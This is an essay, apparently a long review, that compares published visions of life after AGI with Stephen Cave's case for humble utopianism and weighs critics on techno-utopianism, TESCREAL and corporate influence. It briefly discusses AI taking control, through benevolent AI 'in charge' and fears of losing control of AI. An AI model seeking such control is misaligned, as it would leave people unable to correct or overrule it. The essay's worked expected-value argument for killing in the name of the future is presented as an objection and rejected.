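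Suleyman and Amodei disagree about what kind of AI could produce the cures. Amodei has in mind a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs people and robots, and invents new methods with a great deal of autonomy, not just a tool for analysing data. If the cures require such a system, Suleyman's limits would prevent many of the benefits he expects to keep. The best evidence for Suleyman's view is AlphaFold, a narrow system from DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel Prize. But AlphaFold solved a problem that scientists had already defined very clearly, and many problems in biology are less well defined.

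Suleyman admits that less safe systems might develop faster than his, so companies and governments would have to coordinate. Even if Microsoft kept to every limit he describes, a rival that didn't could still shape the world. Microsoft also has a commercial interest here. Fortune (2025) reports that its deal with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Suleyman described his limits just as Microsoft was getting rid of those contractual restrictions. This doesn't make him insincere, but it is a reason to look for rules that would bind Microsoft if it changed its mind.

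### Krier's towns

Séb Krier works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, but his July 2026 sketch of life after AGI is a personal one. He describes working hours, new towns and a government that humans still lead. Thomas More gave readers the same sort of details about his island. They make the future easier to judge, because someone with no opinion about superintelligence will usually know whether she would like to work less or move to a new town.

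The new towns are the most interesting part. Old cities are hard to rearrange because people already live there and many like them as they are. A new town lets people who want something different try it without forcing their neighbours to join in, which is close to what Nozick had in mind. But Brasília was also a new city, and Scott counted it among the failures of overconfident planning. A lot depends on whether future residents get to design the town.

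Human-led government is harder to picture than a town. If an AI drafted a 4,000-page budget and members of parliament approved it after reading the same AI's summary, humans would formally lead that government, but to lead it in practice they would need an independent way to find out what was in the budget and enough time to reject it.

### Forecast, picture or method?

The table compares the four visions with Cave's. The entries are simplified, since most of these writers do more than one thing.

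| | Main form | Detail | Who chooses | If it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Forecast | High on medicine, lower on politics | Markets, then a coalition of democracies | Plans that relied on it fail |
| Bostrom | Picture, as a thought experiment | High on daily life, low on institutions | Humanity, at some later point | Little harm, since nobody has to act on it |
| Suleyman | Method for building AI | Three main uses, few firm rules | Developers, with governments | Benefits fall short, or a rival builds what he avoided |
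| Krier | Picture | Hours, towns, government | People, through a government they lead | Readers can drop one part and keep the rest |
| Cave | Method | Principles and an agenda | "We" | Humility favours revising it |

A forecast is useful even to people who dislike what it predicts. If Amodei is roughly right about cancer, a health ministry should be preparing to run many more clinical trials, whatever kind of society its minister wants. But forecasts of this kind tend to contain social choices that look like technical results. Amodei thinks medical progress will make it much easier to pay for Social Security and Medicare, America's public pensions and health insurance for the old. If people lived to 150 and still retired at 65, they would draw a pension for 85 years. So the finances improve only if healthy people work much longer. Cave's insistence on choosing is useful here because a country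 would have to decide to make that change, probably after a bitter argument.

A detailed picture makes such choices easier to see and argue about. Workers organised for an eight-hour day, and might not have done so for a goal as vague as "flourishing". A detailed picture also gives opponents something definite to attack, which is healthy as long as they can win. But people can get attached to the details. If Krier's new towns turned out to be dull, their supporters might defend them anyway after years of promoting them as pleasant.

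Methods avoid this by saying less about the destination. Kevin Kelly, an American technology writer, goes further than Cave in that direction in *Protopia* (2026). He hopes for a future "marked by small measures of improvement" and rejects utopia even as an ideal. He thinks every benefit brings new problems, progress needs the pressure of problems, and one person's utopia would be another's prison.

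By "utopia" Kelly means a future with no problems, or at least fewer of them, so he is partly arguing against a different idea. A much better society could still have many problems. His claim about pressure is also too broad. Mathematicians work hard on problems that threaten nobody, and few people would want malaria to continue just to motivate researchers.

Small improvements can add up. If life got 1% better every year, and this could be measured, it would be about 2.7 times as good after a century. But small improvements can also lead somewhere nobody would have chosen. A city might widen one road each year, pleasing drivers each time, until nobody could walk to school. Residents with a picture of the city they wanted would have had a reason to stop earlier. This seems the best argument for keeping the word "utopianism" in Cave's proposal, and it works only if his agenda contains a few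 pictures definite enough for people to know when to stop.

The writers also differ in how seriously they take the question of who chooses. Suleyman opens by asking "what kind of AI does the world really want?" and welcomes discussion, but he ends by answering the question himself, describing the superintelligence he believes the world wants. Amodei is wary of companies that shape the world on their own and says it would be good for a group of experts to improve on his guesses. They would probably make better forecasts, but experts in biology have no special right to decide how long other people should work. Bostrom told The Independent that humanity will "at some point" have to deliberate about where to steer. Cave's answer is "we", which is the most inviting of these answers but also the least specific.

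A failed forecast is also easier to recognize than a failed method. If cancer is as deadly as ever ten years after Amodei's country of geniuses arrives, he was wrong. People following a method can always say that they need more consultation or another trial. One remedy is an expiry date. Forethought suggests making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, and a government could do the same with a utopian agenda. If the agenda lapsed after ten years unless people voted to renew it, its supporters would have to point to something that had improved.

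## How was the essay received, and what objections does it face?

Nobody appears to have published a review of Cave's essay. Searches for his name, the title and phrases from the essay had found none by 5 December 2026, eleven weeks after the launch. A few may exist, because search engines can be slow to list new pages and cover podcasts and social media badly.

Journalists who covered the launch mostly wrote about who runs the institute, how close its directors think AGI is, and whether AI companies should slow down. 24matins went into more detail on the essays by Hassabis and by Shah and Dragan. Amodei had called for slower releases only four days earlier, so a rival's reaction was news, and Hassabis's testing plan might one day affect which models Americans can use. A philosopher's case for utopia is less newsworthy, so the lack of coverage of Cave's essay is weak evidence about its quality.

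For now, the only objections available come from people writing about AI utopias in general. These critics are mostly responding to technology executives or the philosophers those executives read, and some might prefer Cave's version to the ones they attack.

### Is it techno-utopianism?

Techno-utopianism is the belief that technology will bring about a much better society by itself, or nearly so. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes it as a dream in which technology fixes a broken world, a body that dies and a mind stuck in matter. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from DAIR, the research institute founded by computer scientist Timnit Gebru, mocks chief executives who promise that AGI will bring utopia "any day now" for seven trillion dollars, a figure it attributes to Sam Altman. Even Amodei, one of those chief executives, wrote that he is often put off by AI leaders who talk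 like prophets leading their people to salvation.

Comparing a belief to a religion doesn't show that it is false. Techno-utopianism is a problem because it gives people a reason to avoid the politics. London and San Francisco are short of homes, although builders have known how to put up blocks of flats for more than a century. Planning rules and existing residents often stop them from building. An AGI might design a cheaper flat, but somebody would still have to persuade the neighbours to accept it.

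Cave isn't a techno-utopian in this sense, because he thinks AGI can "help" establish the conditions for flourishing and that people must choose what it does. But a milder version of the charge may still apply, because he starts from a technology and asks what good it could do. Someone who started from the shortage of homes might conclude that AGI was a minor part of the answer. One test is to ask which items on a utopian agenda would still be worth pursuing if AGI came fifty years late. Making homes cheaper would still be worthwhile, but planning for life without jobs could wait.

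Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, make a related complaint about academic research on existential risk. They say the field is dominated by a "Techno-Utopian Approach", in which existential risk means the loss of a very large amount of value rather than human extinction. Under such a definition, a comfortable and peaceful Earth that never settled other planets could count as a disaster, though most people would be delighted to live there. Cremer and Kemp object that the approach rests on ethical assumptions most people don't share and suits the elites who help create the risks.

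This is a serious problem for anyone who measures the future against the best feasible one, as MacAskill does. Cave largely avoids it because he writes about human flourishing, which most people would recognise as something they want. But he avoids the charge of being undemocratic only if the "we" who decide includes many people who have never heard of existential risk.

### Could a paradise justify anything?

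The philosopher Émile Torres thinks dangerous ideologies are behind the attempt to build AGI. Torres and Timnit Gebru call them TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements. These include transhumanism (improving human bodies and minds with technology), effective altruism (using evidence to do as much good as possible) and longtermism (giving great weight to the distant future).

In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) recalls reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil around 2006, being horrified by the risks he described, and gradually accepting his claim that nothing could stop the technology. Ten years later, Torres was a research assistant on Kurzweil's next book. Torres now rejects that claim and is founding an institute to oppose the TESCREAL ideologies.

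Gebru and Torres trace much of the motivation for AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and argue that talk of "benefiting humanity" helps companies evade accountability. Ugly origins don't refute an idea, since many respectable ideas have them too. But the worry still applies to Cave, because any account of a good life can imply that some people don't fit it. A deaf couple might hear a promise to end deafness as a promise that there will be no more people like them. The best reply is to let deaf people help decide what the promise should be. Some would want a cure and others would want more subtitles and interpreters, and a society could offer both.

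Torres's main argument is about ends and means. If the end is paradise, it is hard to say what people may not do to reach it. This is Berlin's worry about omelettes with much bigger numbers, and the numbers make it worse. Suppose the future could contain a quadrillion people (10¹⁵), and someone believes that killing four people today would lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion. The expected gain is

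10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁹ = 1,000,000 lives,

at a cost of four.

This argument works even if the would-be killer is humble about the facts and admits that the killing might instead raise the risk by one in a billion. If *p* is the probability that it lowers the risk, the expected gain becomes 1,000,000 × (2*p* − 1), which is more than four whenever *p* is above 0.500002. The killer would therefore still go ahead if they thought the killing was only very slightly more likely to lower the risk than to raise it.

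Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that hardly anyone reasons like this outside a seminar. Longtermist philosophers generally treat such conclusions as paradoxes and look for the mistake. Brennan adds that a person who decides an atrocity is justified is far more likely to be wrong than right. That would defeat the sum above if *p* fell below a half. But if a killing that failed to help would leave the risk unchanged, even a small chance of its helping would be enough for the sum to favor it. A flat rule against killing people seems safer than any adjustment to the sum.

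Brennan is convincing on the narrower point that Torres has found little evidence of longtermists acting on these arguments. Every social movement does much of what Torres objects to, such as raising money and advising governments. But the lack of atrocities so far is only modestly reassuring, because few longtermists had much power until recently.

Cave's thesis doesn't depend on there being a quadrillion future people, and the goal of a society with good conditions for human life is less likely than paradise to carry people away. Still, humility won't provide all the protection he might want. His agenda would also need rules about what nobody may do in its name, such as Popper's ban on sacrificing one generation for the sake of the next.

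According to Brennan, Torres also recommends humility, along with closeness to nature and lower birth rates. Brennan reports that Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation but gives few details of the society that would result, and asks what would happen to premature babies who need machines to survive. This poses a small problem for Cave, because if humility can lead one person to call for an end to innovation and another to a hopeful plan for AGI, an appeal to humility alone gives people very little help in choosing a society.

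### Inevitability and distraction

O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks that talk of superintelligence is mainly "a strategy for power" and that it draws attention to distant catastrophes and away from people AI already affects, such as a warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm tracks and directs.

He writes mostly about predictions of doom, but promises of utopia could have the same effect. For example, a company that promises everyone a three-day week in 2040 may find it easier to get away with timing its employees' toilet breaks in 2026.

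His evidence is mixed. He points to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which placed its strictest duties on developers of the most capable models, but President Trump revoked it eleven months before O'Sullivan's essay appeared. He also concedes that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms. For example, the Act bans most uses of AI to read employees' emotions.

A utopian can also use the future to draw attention to the present. Describing a good workplace in detail makes bad ones look worse, and a utopian agenda could start by giving warehouse workers a say in any software that sets their pace. Whether O'Sullivan's objection applies to Cave depends on what is at the top of his agenda.

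O'Sullivan's other complaint is that executives describe AGI as something that is coming whether people like it or not. He thinks that when they say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us". Cave partly agrees with him, since both treat the future as something people choose. But O'Sullivan also wants people to ask whether anyone should build AGI, while Cave's thesis starts by asking which transformations they want from it. Starting there leaves out people who don't want AGI built at all.

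Cave could accept this without giving up much. His thesis is conditional, and it is compatible with deciding that the best society with AGI is one that waited thirty years for it. He would then need to treat waiting as one of the options, which might be awkward on a platform whose directors are trying to build AGI.

A sceptic could go further and say there is no good evidence for either the utopia or the apocalypse. O'Sullivan observes that since the mid-twentieth century researchers have kept promising human-level AI in a couple of decades. He thinks this timeline is convenient because it is near enough to attract investment and far enough away to delay accountability.

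The record is a good reason to distrust predicted dates, but it doesn't show that the latest forecast is wrong. AI has improved enormously since the earlier ones, and a forecaster who is wrong seven times can be right the eighth. Some current forecasts also no longer fit the pattern of choosing a date too distant to check. Teslo reports that many circles in San Francisco discuss AI that improves itself into superintelligence as perhaps only months away.

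McManus's "hope without guarantees" doesn't depend on a forecast, but it still requires some evidence. Someone who hopes AGI will end loneliness should be able to explain how it could, even if they can't say when.

If AGI arrives as soon as the shorter forecasts predict, the bigger difficulty is that people may have too little time to choose a future. Teslo complains that even the optimistic visions leave little room for human self-determination, because so many of them end with a kind AI in charge. Cave's insistence that people decide their future answers this objection only if they keep deciding after AGI arrives. People could freely choose to hand control to a kind AI and might live comfortably under it, but they would need its permission if they later wanted something different.

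### Too much utopia, or too little?

In September the AI researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that many people building advanced AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone within a decade. The New York Times argued in a response editorial that society can restrain a dangerous technology "once it decides to". Mudd thinks the editorial does not explain the hard part, how a society comes to see the danger clearly enough to decide.

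Mudd draws on Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote after Hiroshima about the "Promethean gap" between what people can make and the much smaller range of things they can imagine. One death is easier to picture than a thousand, for example. She thinks losing control of AI is harder still to picture because there is no image for it like the mushroom cloud. But people who want faster AI development imagine its rewards all too vividly. Altman has talked about uploading his brain, Elon Musk wants humanity to live on several planets, and the investor Marc Andreessen has written of becoming "technological supermen".

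If Mudd is right, another utopia would add to the side of the argument that already gets too much weight. This may be the most awkward objection for Cave, because even a modest and humble picture of a pleasant future might make readers a little more willing to take risks to get there.

But the paradises Mudd mentions are rich in technology and poor in daily life. If Altman uploaded his brain, somebody would own the computer it ran on and might charge him more to use it. Altman's fans rarely discuss this. Anders's gap also seems to apply to good outcomes, since nobody can picture eight billion happy lives any better than eight billion deaths. Picturing something smaller might even make people more careful. A father who has thought about what his daughter's life could be like at forty has a clearer idea of what a catastrophe would take from her. Researchers could test this guess by having some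 people read a description of a good, ordinary future and others read nothing, then asking both groups how much risk from AI they would accept.

In *Our culture needs to defeat dystopia*, McKee makes nearly the opposite complaint. He thinks young people despair because films, news and books are full of dystopias, and he blames the humanities for not turning scientific breakthroughs into hopeful stories. He wants everyone to become a futurist, meaning someone who works towards the best future that science and technology can provide. He says the public would have every reason to be optimistic if they knew what was already possible.

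That last claim doesn't fit the polling very well. Many Americans in Anthropic's survey didn't want AI in their own jobs, even for the tasks they thought it did best. McKee's favourite precedent, the Moon landings, also met more opposition than he suggests. He credits them with a wave of optimism that drew record numbers of students into science, but most polls in the 1960s found that Americans didn't think the Apollo programme was worth its cost. The day before Apollo 11 took off, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy led poor families to the launch site to protest against the spending.

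McKee also mentions the original Futurists, calling them Italian optimists who painted "a future of speed and endeavor". Their founder, Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, also praised war as the world's only hygiene, and in 1919 he helped write the manifesto of Mussolini's new movement. The Futurists' abundant hope and near-total lack of humility are a good reason to want both qualities, as Cave does.

### Does it matter that Google published it?

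Google has an obvious interest in people feeling hopeful about AGI. Hope could make customers more willing to use its products, voters less keen to restrict them and talented graduates happier to work there. Publishing a Cambridge philosopher also gives the company's platform some seriousness, while Cave gains a large audience. The DeepMind Institute advertises bold thinking "from the lab that pioneered the field" on its home page, which is slightly at odds with its statement that the essays aren't Google's official view.

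None of this makes Cave's argument wrong. Readers can check his reasons for themselves, and where he published them doesn't affect how good they are. His earlier work also gives some grounds for trusting his independence, because he reported worries from his survey of the British public that a company wouldn't pay to hear.

Neither the disclaimer nor Cave's post at Cambridge removes the problem, which is mostly about which essays are commissioned and published. Suppose ten philosophers write sincere essays on AGI. Six are hopeful and four think nobody should build it. If an editor publishes only the hopeful ones, readers get a false impression of what philosophers think, even though every author was honest. There is no evidence that the institute turned anyone away, but readers rarely find out about essays an editor never commissioned.

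O'Sullivan would be less impressed than most people by Cave's university post, because he argues that universities short of money set up AI centres to attract industry funding. Their research, he says, then lends scholarly authority to the industry's story. This is a general criticism and doesn't prove anything about Cave. Authors usually disclose grants and payments in their acknowledgements, so readers can check that section of Cave's essay.

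Google's record with critics is mixed. Before founding DAIR, Gebru co-led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. In late November 2020, managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. She left in early December. She says Google fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. That was six years ago and in a different part of the company, but a researcher considering writing something hostile for the new platform would probably remember it.

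Cave's thesis would be inconvenient for Google if the company took it literally. If the public must decide which transformations it wants, Google would have to drop a profitable product when the public said no. The history of AI companies suggests this is a lot to expect. O'Sullivan recounts that OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and he came back within days. O'Sullivan concludes that it was all about profit. That seems too simple, since the board explained itself badly and some employees may have trusted Altman, but the board did lose despite having the formal power to decide.

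The company's interest damages the essay most where its summary is vaguest, on who "we" are and what happens when "we" disagree with Google. An appeal to everyone in general places no constraint on the company. A proposal to give a specific parliament or regulator the power to stop a launch would be much harder to dismiss as publicity. The directors could also address the suspicion by publishing a well-argued case that Google shouldn't build AGI at all, which was not the subject of any of the essays at the launch.
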